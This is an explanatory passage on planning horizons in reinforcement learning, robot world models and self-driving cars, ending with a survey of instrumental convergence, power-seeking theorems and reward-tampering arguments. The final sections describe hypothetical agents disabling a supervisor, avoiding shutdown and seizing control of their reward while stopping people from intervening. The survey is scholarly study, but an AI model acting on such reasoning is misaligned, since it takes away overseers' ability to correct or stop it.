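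Their analysis gives a limit on how far the agent's real performance can fall below its performance in the branched rollouts. Two of the terms add up neatly, which leaves

2Rmax · [γᵏεπ / (1 − γ)² + kεm / (1 − γ)]

where επ measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and εm measures the model's error per step. The first term falls as k grows, because longer rollouts reveal more about the current policy. The second rises with k because the model's errors accumulate. At γ = 0.99, imagining even one step improves the guarantee only if εm is smaller than επ. If εm is 90 percent of επ, the guarantee is strongest at 11 steps, and if it is half, at 69.

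The researchers first assumed that the model's error would rise sharply whenever the policy changed. Under that assumption, their guarantee was strongest at k = 0, where the model is not used. They then measured the error and found that it rose more slowly for models trained on more data. This fits the result of Jiang and colleagues that more data justifies a longer horizon.

Janner and colleagues varied the rollout length, the number of steps the model predicts ahead, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task lasts 1,000 steps. The robot learned fastest when they gradually raised the length from 1 to 15 steps during training, but keeping it at 1 gave much of the same benefit. The model was accurate enough to predict 200 steps ahead, but rollouts of that length trained the robot less well than short ones. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

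To check for model exploitation, they also compared the rewards that the trained Hopper policy earned in the model and in the real simulator. The two agreed closely, and across the other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real reward. This result can't be credited to short rollouts alone, because the method also drew its predictions from several models at random, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit the faults of any single one.

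The agent still learned to pursue rewards that came well after its rollouts ended, because a separate part of the algorithm estimated the long-run reward from each situation, using a discount factor that gave weight to distant rewards. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 steps in the simulator to match what a leading algorithm without a world model achieved in 3 million.

A single rollout length is a compromise if the model is good in some places and poor in others. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second predictor to estimate how much model error would accumulate over each possible horizon from a given situation. Their method combines the value estimates from all the horizons and gives each one a weight proportional to

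exp(−E/τ)

where E is the predicted accumulated error and τ controls how strictly the method penalises it. In most of their tests τ was 0.01, so a horizon with a predicted error of 0.02 got about 14 percent of the weight of an error-free one.

One experiment used a maze of four rooms and a model that was perfect in three of them but made random predictions in the fourth. Learning with a fixed five-step horizon failed to converge. A method that adapted its horizon looked further ahead in the three rooms where the model was accurate, hardly looked ahead in the fourth, and learned faster than an agent with no model.

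The maze model was fixed in advance, which made its errors easier to learn. When Xiao and colleagues had the agent learn its world model during the task, the adaptive method did not improve results, because the error estimates lagged behind the changing model. The best fixed horizon in those tests was a single step. The adaptive method outperformed fixed horizons only after they trained the world model on just the half of the data with the smallest predicted errors, which meant no longer trying to model the difficult parts. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) later combined the two ideas in branched rollouts that adapt to estimates of where the model is reliable.

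### Robot world models in 2026

Robot world models now usually work from camera images. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a *latent* state, and a second network predicts how an action will change it. The planner picks the sequence of actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still treats compounding prediction errors, and planners that exploit them, as causes of failure. Its remedies include being cautious about how many steps ahead the model predicts.

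Planning further ahead sometimes makes robots with imperfect models perform worse. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026) describes an assembly system trained with a look-ahead of 3 steps and tested with longer ones, using 640 attempts for each combination of settings.

| Task | Success at 3 steps | At 8 steps | At 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 98.1% | 94.7% | 79.7% |
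| Gear meshing | 94.8% | 96.2% | 69.7% |
| Nut threading | 89.2% | 70.2% | 50.6% |

The system also adjusted its actions to keep contact forces below a set limit. The robot failed at the task more often when it planned further ahead, but no attempt exceeded the force limit at any look-ahead.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compared plans of 5 and 30 steps, and the longer plans succeeded more often. When the planner saw only the first image and then continued from its own predictions for up to 100 steps, success rose from 23 percent with short plans to 36 percent with long ones. When it received a new image and replanned after every step, success rose from 30 to 52 percent. Replanning from new images added 7 percentage points for short plans and 16 for long ones, probably because a five-step plan often ended too far from the goal to show which first step was best.

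*UniJEPA* (2026) reports a result between these two cases. The success rate rose from 68.4 to 75.8 percent when the look-ahead went from 2 steps to 5, but going to 10 steps added little and halved the planning speed.

These experiments used different tasks and models, so they can't show why the best look-ahead differs. One plausible reason is that a plan has to be long enough to show progress towards the goal but not much longer than the predictions the model was trained to make. The assembly system did best, or within 1.4 percentage points of its best, at the look-ahead it was trained with. The tree-search experiment by Jiang and colleagues showed that longer plans are also harder to search, so some of the decline may come from the planner and not the model.

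Distant goals remain difficult. *JointGV* (2026) tested a published world model, DINO-WM, on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. With a horizon of 25 steps, the planner almost always succeeded. At 50 steps it succeeded in 5 of 50 attempts, and at 125 it never did. With an added module that corrected the model's predictions, the planner succeeded 8 or 9 times at 50 steps but still never at 125.

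Training a model on its own predictions can help for much the same reason that DAgger does, because it exposes the model to the errors it will later make. In *Beyond a single latent space* (2026), a planner reached goals 100 steps away in 32 percent of attempts when its model had been trained to predict one step at a time. Training on runs of five predictions raised this to 69 percent, but with runs of ten it was only 37 percent. These are averages over three repetitions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large.

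A model's accuracy over a single step is a poor guide to how well it plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a navigation task with distant goals. The version with the smallest one-step error was the worst planner, succeeding in 12 percent of attempts, against 54 percent for the best. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, so the comparison doesn't show that greater accuracy made planning worse.

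A model can also predict further ahead by taking larger time steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared a detailed model, which needs up to 16 successive predictions to look two seconds ahead, with a coarse one that needs only one. The detailed model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the coarse model from about one and a half seconds. A robot can therefore use the coarse model to choose a general route and the detailed one to work out its next movements.

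## Self-driving cars and how far ahead they plan, 2007–2026

Most of the world models in the previous section described objects that move only when the robot moves them. A self-driving car also has to forecast drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who have their own aims and react to the car. Driverless cars faced this problem on a large scale in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government race through a mock town where they shared the streets with each other and with human drivers. The cars from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed, and the teams' joint investigation listed a failure to anticipate the other vehicle's intentions as one of the contributing factors.

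### From sensors to steering

Most self-driving systems repeat four stages many times a second:

1. *Perception* turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) into a list of nearby objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "cyclist".
2. *Prediction* forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds.
3. *Planning* compares possible trajectories for the car with those forecasts and picks one.
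4. *Control* turns the start of that trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking.

Engineers usually make a car's plan cover the same length of time as its forecasts of how other road users will move, because they have nothing to check the plan against beyond that point. The commitment length, which is how long the car follows a plan before replacing it, is much shorter, often a tenth of a second or less.

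Simulated traffic tends to become less realistic when the program generating it carries out more of each plan before replanning. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared six such programs at replanning intervals of 1 to 5 seconds. The realism score fell when cars left the road, strayed from recorded paths or accelerated unnaturally. All six programs scored lower at 4 seconds than at 1 second, although most scored slightly higher at 5 seconds than at 4. The programs were set to steer some cars towards collisions, so the results may not apply to ordinary driving.

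### The 2018 Uber crash

Forecasting an object's path usually requires a record of where it has been. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 100 m away.

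The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its classification switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the class changed, the prediction stage ignored the positions recorded under the previous class, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road. For most of the 5.6 seconds, it forecast that she would either stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane.

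The system didn't predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to stop the car from braking for false alarms, so the car started to slow down only 0.2 seconds before it hit her. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed.

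Predicting further ahead would not have fixed these forecasts, because software that treats an object as stationary will still predict no movement over ten seconds.

### How far ahead a car needs to look

In *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (2024), Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues measured how far ahead a car would need to predict if its forecasts were always right. They simulated the most common kind of collision between a car and a pedestrian, in which someone crosses from the right in plain view. Their 6,600 runs covered every combination of three car speeds, 100 walking speeds and 22 prediction horizons from 0 to 20 seconds. In each run, the simulator gave the planner the pedestrian's true future path.

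| Car's speed | Shortest look-ahead that avoided every collision | Look-ahead with the least delay | Look-ahead with the most comfortable braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.8 s | 8 s | 10 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.2 s | 7 s | 15 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.6 s | 8 s | 15 s |

A look-ahead just long enough to avoid a collision made the car slow and uncomfortable. Delays were longest with a look-ahead of about 2 seconds, which made a trip at 50 km/h take 17.5 percent longer than on an empty road. With 8 seconds, the trip took 9.8 percent longer. Seeing further ahead probably helps because the car can ease off early and let the person pass, instead of braking hard and then speeding up again.

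The comfort results follow roughly from the researchers' definition of comfortable braking, which was at most 0.89 m/s². At that rate, a car takes 9.4 seconds to stop from 30 km/h and 15.6 seconds from 50 km/h. These times are close to the best look-aheads of 10 and 15 seconds, although the car didn't have to stop completely in every run.

Longer look-aheads also slowed the planner, which the researchers had set to produce 20 plans a second. In one example, it produced between 12 and 20 a second with a 10-second look-ahead. With a 20-second look-ahead, it produced fewer than 10, and the car's acceleration swung back and forth. Very harsh braking was rarest with look-aheads of 7 to 10 seconds and became more common beyond that. With a faster computer, the best look-ahead might therefore have been longer.

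Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues recommend a forecasting horizon of 11.8 seconds for city driving, giving comfort and travel time equal weight once the car is safe. For a driverless food delivery, with no passengers to feel the braking, the same method gives 7.9 seconds. Both figures depend on perfect forecasts. Of the 14 popular data sets they list for training forecasting programs, none has a reported horizon above 8 seconds.

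The main drawback of looking further ahead is that forecasts get worse, and perfect forecasts remove it. At the average walking speed in the simulations, a pedestrian is still 20 m from the car's path 15 seconds before reaching it, and may not yet have decided to cross. The simulated pedestrians also never reacted to the car, and nothing hid them from view. The 1.6-second result is therefore best read as the minimum this planner needed under ideal conditions. A real car also needs time to detect the pedestrian and predict their path.

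### When the forecasts are learned

*BITS* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared planning horizons using forecasts learned from data. BITS generates simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars. Each simulated car plans much as a real self-driving car would: it samples possible trajectories, forecasts where the neighbouring cars will go, and picks the trajectory with the lowest penalty for collisions and leaving the road.

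Xu and colleagues trained four versions of the program on recorded traffic, with look-aheads of 1, 2, 5 and 8 seconds, and tested them in 20-second simulations. With a 1-second look-ahead, 8.9 percent of the cars crashed or spent more than a second off the road. The figure was 10.0 percent at 2 seconds, 23.9 percent at 5 and 32.4 percent at 8. They attribute the increase to wrong forecasts of the distant future, which caused serious planning mistakes. The cars with short look-aheads, however, drove less smoothly, with more braking and accelerating.

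The failure rates are weak evidence of how the cars would perform on real roads. When the researchers replayed the original recordings, 18.4 percent of the cars were counted as failing, mostly because the recorded outlines of vehicles were inaccurate enough to overlap. Each version also had its own trained networks, so the versions differed in more than how far they looked ahead.

Even so, the results differ greatly from those of the pedestrian simulations. Increasing the look-ahead from 1 second to 8 eliminated the remaining collisions with perfect forecasts but more than tripled failures with learned ones. The planners and traffic also differed, but the result fits the finding by Jiang and colleagues that shorter horizons work better when the model is less accurate.

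### The freezing robot problem

A planner can allow for uncertain forecasts by avoiding everywhere that another road user might be. The difficulty is that this area grows quickly with time. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Planning for Self-Driving Via Adaptive Constrained ILQR*, assume that another car may brake at up to 4 m/s² or accelerate at up to 6 m/s². The gap between the furthest-back and furthest-forward positions it could reach after t seconds is then

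½ · (6 + 4) · t² = 5t² metres

as long as the car hasn't stopped. After half a second the gap is 1.25 m. For a car that starts at 54 km/h, it is about 80 m after 4 seconds. Steering widens the area sideways as well, and eventually it may block the whole road.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the "freezing robot" problem. When a robot's surroundings in a crowd become complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive moves, even though a person could walk through the same crowd.

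Looking further ahead can be enough to stop a planner from finding a safe path. Suppose a person is walking towards a robot down the middle of a corridor 4 m wide, and the robot's uncertainty about the person's sideways position grows by half a metre in each direction for every second of look-ahead. One second ahead, the person could be anywhere in a strip 1 m wide, which leaves room to pass. Four seconds ahead, the strip fills the corridor, so a planner that must avoid all of it can't find a way past.

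A robot can also freeze when its forecasts are precise. If three people walk side by side towards the robot and the planner forecasts each of them as though the robot weren't there, the planner finds no gap, even though the people would probably move apart. Better forecasts of each person in isolation would not solve this, because they would still leave out how people respond to the robot.

Trautman proposed predicting the paths of the people and the robot jointly. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) describes the method, called interacting Gaussian processes, which also accounts for how people cooperate to avoid collisions. A robot using it can plan a path through a gap that hasn't opened yet because the method predicts that the crowd will make room.

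A robot that expects people to make room for it depends on their cooperation for its safety. A pedestrian who makes room for a slow robot in a cafeteria may not notice a car, and a driver may refuse to give way. A car that trusts too much in cooperation pulls out in front of someone who won't brake, but without enough trust it gets stuck at a busy junction.

Pan and colleagues instead divided a 4-second forecast by time. For the first half second, their planner avoids every position the other car could reach within the assumed limits. For the remaining 3.5 seconds, it uses only a single best guess of where the car will be. Each plan took about 65 milliseconds in simulation, so the planner could replan several times within that first half second.

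The planner can still fail if its best guess for the later seconds is wrong, because the car may reach a position from which no safe plan remains. A car at 50 km/h covers only 7 m in half a second and can't stop in that distance. In the pedestrian simulations, the planner needed 1.6 seconds of correct forecasts at that speed.

### Accurate forecasts and poor driving

Researchers often train a driving program to forecast the path a human driver took in a recording, then judge it by how closely its forecasts match that path. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that the programs that forecast best could drive poorly. They tested planners on 1,118 15-second scenarios in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving.

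nuPlan gives three scores from 0 to 100. The open-loop score depends on how closely the planner's 8-second forecast matches the human driver's path. For the two closed-loop scores, the planner drives the car, and the simulator rewards it for making progress, staying on the road, driving comfortably and not causing collisions. In one of these tests the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and in the other they react.

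| Planner | Method | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 76 | 45 | 44 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 82 | 57 | 54 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules plus short simulations | 44 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed plus a learned correction | 84 | 93 | 92 |
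| Recorded human path | Replay | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) dates from 2000 and consists of little more than a formula for following the car ahead along the middle of a lane:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s* the gap it should keep. The maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ are constants that an engineer chooses. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. When the gap shrinks to s*, the last term equals 1 and the car stops accelerating. If the gap shrinks further, the car brakes. The rule involves no forecasting, yet it beat all the learned planners in closed loop.

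PDM-Open, which had the best open-loop score of any planner, was a small neural network whose only inputs were the centre line of its route and its own motion over the previous two seconds. It had no information about other vehicles. People mostly follow their lane at a steady speed, so a program can predict a recorded path well without knowing what would make the driver brake. In one closed-loop scenario, PDM-Open began extrapolating its own errors within half a second and eventually left the road. DAgger was designed to reduce this kind of compounding error.

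The open-loop score can also penalise good driving. In the same scenario, IDM took a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road, but it got a low open-loop score because its forecast was far from the recorded path.

Dauner and colleagues added a short look-ahead to IDM to improve closed-loop driving. The new planner, PDM-Closed, combines five target speeds with three positions within the lane to produce 15 possible trajectories. It simulates each one for 4 seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps their current speed and direction, and picks the one with the best score. If even that one leads to a collision within 2 seconds, the car makes an emergency stop. An early version of the combined planner, PDM-Hybrid, won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams.

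PDM-Hybrid starts with the trajectory from PDM-Closed and uses a neural network to correct the part more than 2 seconds ahead. The correction raised the open-loop score from 44 to 84 but left both closed-loop scores unchanged. When the network also corrected the first 2 seconds, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score in reacting traffic dropped from 92 to 58.

Dauner and colleagues concluded that accurate long-range forecasting adds little or nothing to closed-loop planning. Their test of PDM-Hybrid can't support such a broad conclusion. nuPlan's controller used only the first 2 seconds of each trajectory, and PDM-Hybrid corrected only the part after that, so the car drove identically however good the correction was.

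PDM-Closed used its look-ahead to drive, comparing 4-second simulations before choosing its first action. Removing its forecasts of other road users lowered its score from 92 to 86 in tests where traffic reacted to the car. A few seconds of crude forecasting therefore helped, but the study does not show whether a more accurate or longer forecast would help more if the planner used it to choose between trajectories.

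The scenarios may also have required little foresight, since PDM-Closed scored above 90 without ever changing lanes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten et al., 2024) later introduced a harder closed-loop test, built from the same simulator, with roadworks, crash sites, jaywalkers and overtaking with oncoming traffic. To overtake a parked car, a planner has to give up progress for a few seconds while it waits for a gap, much as Shakey had to drive away from the box to reach it. Neither the rule-based nor the learned planners could get through the new scenarios safely. The best performer combined a language model, which chose the general manoeuvre, with a rule-based planner, which worked out the trajectory.

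### Six-second plans in 2026

Many recent systems are *end-to-end*, meaning that engineers train perception, prediction and planning together as one neural network. *Not All History Helps* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared its own system, StableDrive, with published results for ten others. All results came from open-loop tests on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. Between 0.01 and 0.25 percent of planned paths overlapped another road user at 1 second ahead, rising to between 1.78 and 2.51 percent at 6 seconds.

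For every system, the collision rate at 6 seconds was roughly four to six times the rate at 3 seconds. Ross and Bagnell's T²ε result also allows a fourfold increase when the time doubles, but that kind of compounding error can't arise in an open-loop test. A simpler explanation is that small errors in speed and acceleration add up over a single plan. If a planner misjudges acceleration by a constant 0.1 m/s², its position is off by 5 cm after 1 second and by 1.8 m after 6.

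Reusing old plans can add further errors. To keep a car from switching plans several times a second, some planners start each new plan from the previous one. This works while the car is cruising, but if traffic starts to brake, the old plan is still based on traffic that keeps moving. Liu and colleagues show an example in which an earlier system, MomAD, stays close to the human driver's path for 3 seconds, then drifts away and overlaps another vehicle by the sixth second. StableDrive learns to give the previous plan less weight when it no longer fits the situation. It also did better when it used only the last plan than when it used the last two or four.

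The test covered 189 moments from drives with a lot of stopping, starting and braking. At 3 seconds, StableDrive's collision rate was 0.4 percent and MomAD's was 2.6 percent. At 6 seconds, the rates were 4.2 percent and 5.6 percent. With so few moments, each gap amounts to only a handful of plans.

Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026) added explicit reasoning to an end-to-end system in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*. A language model writes driving rules for the current scene, and a logic program resolves conflicts between them and picks an action such as "yield". A neural network then turns the action into a trajectory, using a simple physical model of how a car moves. In open-loop tests, the system's average collision rate between 4 and 6 seconds ahead was 0.65 percent, compared with 1.46 percent for MomAD.

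A separate version with a 3-second look-ahead had a higher collision rate than MomAD at 1 second (0.03 percent versus 0.01 percent). Wei and AbdAlmageed attribute this to a trade-off between a coherent long plan and quick reactions, though the difference is very small. A bigger problem is that the language model needed about a second to write its rules for each set of camera images. This delay doesn't matter when the system runs on recordings, but a car moving at 50 km/h travels 14 m in that time.

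In the closed-loop test, the language model therefore ran in the background and updated its rules every 1.5 seconds of simulated time, while the logic program made a new decision ten times a second. This system successfully completed 21.8 percent of 220 simulated routes, compared with 18.1 percent for MomAD. The routes included difficult interactions and came from a different simulator, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the open-loop ones. But an open-loop collision rate of 1 or 2 percent at 6 seconds did little to predict that both systems would fail on about four routes out of five.

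## Instrumental detours, from theory to tests, 2008–2026

An *instrumental detour* is behaviour that brings no reward itself but makes later reward easier to get, such as Shakey's trip through a third room to reach the box. Most detours are harmless. Since 2008, researchers have debated whether capable agents would also take detours to gain resources or control over people, or to avoid being switched off.

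### When a detour pays

Suppose the coffee robot earns r points per step if it carries on as it is. It could instead spend d steps earning nothing and then earn R points per step for good. Carrying on is worth r/(1−γ) in total. The detour's rewards start d steps late, so they are worth γᵈR/(1−γ), and the detour pays when

γᵈR > r

| Length of detour | Reward afterwards (r = 1) | γ must exceed | Horizon, 1/(1−γ) |
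|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2 per step | 0.933 | 15 steps |
| 100 steps | 2 per step | 0.993 | 145 steps |
| 10 steps | 10 per step | 0.794 | 5 steps |
| 100 steps | 10 per step | 0.977 | 44 steps |

The horizon an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the length of the detour, and a bigger payoff shortens it.

A longer task can also make a detour worthwhile for an agent whose training hasn't changed. Suppose the agent can either earn r per step from the start or spend d steps earning nothing and then earn R per step. If the task ends after T steps and rewards aren't discounted, the detour increases total reward only when T is greater than dR/(R − r). With r = 1 and R = 2, a 100-step detour lowers the total in a 150-step task but raises it in a 250-step one.

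Risk makes a detour less worthwhile. If the detour succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the robot with nothing, the condition for taking it becomes qγᵈR > r. With R = 2, a detour that fails half the time is never worth taking, however far-sighted the robot is.

The same inequality applies to harmless and harmful detours. Suppose a key to a locked corridor would let the robot make twice as many deliveries, and fetching it takes 10 steps. Suppose a supervisor also pauses the robot half the time, and disabling the supervisor takes 10 steps. Either detour raises the robot's reward from 1 point per step to 2, so both are worth taking once γ exceeds 0.933. To make the robot treat them differently, its engineers would have to penalise disabling the supervisor, make the attempt likely to fail, or keep the robot from learning that it is possible.

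### The argument for instrumental convergence

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still do harm unless people designed it carefully, because sufficiently advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the argument into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not share human goals. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources among these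 aims. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, illustrates the survival aim with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot can't fetch the coffee if it no longer works.

The argument is weakest where it infers that agents are likely to pursue something because it is useful. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes too much time and would probably fail. In the detour inequality, R may be very large, but d is also large and q is small.

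Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals at once. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. The argument for catastrophe also requires that agents seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Many might seek some power but less than that, just as most people want a salary but hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

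### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. They studied *optimal policies*, which earn the most discounted reward possible in a given environment. They defined the *power* of a situation s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1−γ)/γ · average of [V(s) − R(s)]

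V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state a robot can be in has a random reward between 0 and 1. A switched-off robot stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. A robot that can settle in the better of two rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards.

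A small example shows what the discount factor does. A robot stands at a junction with two exits. One leads straight to a shutdown state that it can never leave. The other leads down a one-way corridor of d steps to n rooms, and the robot can stay in whichever room it prefers. Every place again has a random reward between 0 and 1, including the shutdown state. The share of reward functions for which shutdown is the best choice is

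1/2 − γᵈ · [n/(n+1) − 1/2]

where n/(n+1) is the average reward in the best of n rooms.

| γ | Two rooms, 1 step away | 99 rooms, 10 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 34% | 6% |
| Close to 1 | 33% | 1% |

A robot with γ = 0 compares only the shutdown state with the first step of the corridor, so the number of rooms makes no difference. As γ rises, the rooms matter more and shutdown is less often the best choice. The rooms' influence depends on γᵈ, the same factor that determines whether a detour is worthwhile.

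Turner and colleagues' general results don't assume random rewards. For any reward function, they consider every way of assigning the same rewards to different states and count how many assignments favor each option. For example, if a shutdown state and two rooms have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, there are six assignments. An agent that cares only about where it ends up prefers shutdown in the two assignments that give shutdown the 3, and a room in the other four. "Most reward functions" means that, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many assignments favor the option that keeps more possibilities open as favor the alternative.

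"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves one version of its claim for every value of γ, but that version requires one part of the environment to contain an exact copy of the choices in another, including their timing, which few environments do. The paper's result on shutdown applies much more widely, but the proof covers only agents that maximise their average reward per step, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that gains power in the limit also gains it when γ is close enough to 1. In the junction example, how close γ has to be depends on how far away the rooms are.

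Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is an unnecessary detour for the rest. Their results are therefore not true merely by definition. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

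### Trained agents and lucky agents

The theorems describe optimal policies, which real training rarely produces. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this and cautioned that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner called maximising an objective "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing well-behaved AI.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli argued that an agent can tend to seek power without being optimal, as long as changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect its choices towards many different outcomes. The earlier theorem had shown that, in a toy environment, at least half the versions of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli raised that figure to at least three-quarters.

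Neither change answers Thorstad's main objection, which is that the count reveals little about a particular agent. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most ways of shuffling those values would make it avoid shutdown, but with its actual values it chooses shutdown. The count matters only if training could easily have produced one of the shuffled versions. Thorstad compares this with a person who helps an old lady across the street. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't mean the person nearly became a criminal.

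Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They noted that some versions of a reward function are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good one. But the researchers thought it might be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad's other main objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 99 states and the rest of the building has two rooms, the best place is in Dreamland for 98 percent of random reward functions. The counting argument implies that most agents would go there voluntarily, which would make them easy to control. If that seems wrong because a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour and doesn't support the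 argument about shutdown either.

These objections work well against predictions about agents whose goals are unknown, but matter less when the reward function is known. The coffee robot earns points for deliveries and none while it is off, so we can tell without counting reward functions that its training gives it no reason to accept shutdown. Whether it would learn to resist depends on what it can do, what it tried in training and whether its engineers penalised resistance.

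### Options are not the same as survival

Gallow asked what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random, and found three biases. Such an agent somewhat favours choices that leave less to chance, often prefers to keep its present desires, and favours choices that lead to more choices later.

Gallow illustrates the last bias with a game in which the agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, the first has only a one in ten chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent will probably wait.

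A bias towards having more choices is not the same as a bias towards survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which it gets the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. By the same reasoning, killing off humanity might leave an agent with fewer choices, since other people's actions give it many of its decisions. Gallow found no general bias towards gaining resources, better technology or better thinking.

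Philosophers also dispute whether agents would preserve their goals, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow considers most plausible. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational about means and ends.

Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. Power helps with most final goals, but without knowing an agent's goals it is often impossible to say which of its options gives it more power. For example, an extra computer and an extra ally may help with different goals. Predictions become easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control, because such control would help with nearly any goal.

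Neither Gallow nor Tarsney gives the agent a discount factor. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, however long those take to reach, so their horizon is in effect very long. A desire for speed can remove the reason for a detour. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather extra resources, because doing so would delay the delivery.

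### Agents that take control of their own reward

Suppose a satisfied customer presses a button that sends the coffee robot a point after each delivery. The robot's experience fits two explanations equally well: points come from satisfying customers, or they come from the button being pressed. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would notice this ambiguity, and that nothing it observes could rule out the second explanation.

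Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent learns what its reward depends on from experience, and considers both explanations.
2. It can test them cheaply, for example by pressing the button itself after failing to make a delivery.
3. If pressing the button produces a point, the agent has reason to take control of the button.
4. People might take the button back, so the agent also has reason to stop them.

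In the detour inequality, r is what the robot earns from deliveries, R is one point per step, and d is the time it takes to secure the button. The test in step 2 is also a small detour, because the robot gives up a little reward now for information that is useful later.

The argument needs strong assumptions. The agent has to be able to think of the unintended explanation and must not have a strong built-in preference for the intended one. It has to plan rationally under uncertainty and lose little by testing the explanations. Its actions have to be varied enough to make control of the reward physically possible, which isn't true of a program that can only choose chess moves. It must also be able to outmanoeuvre the people who try to stop it. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues concluded that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival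 of humanity".

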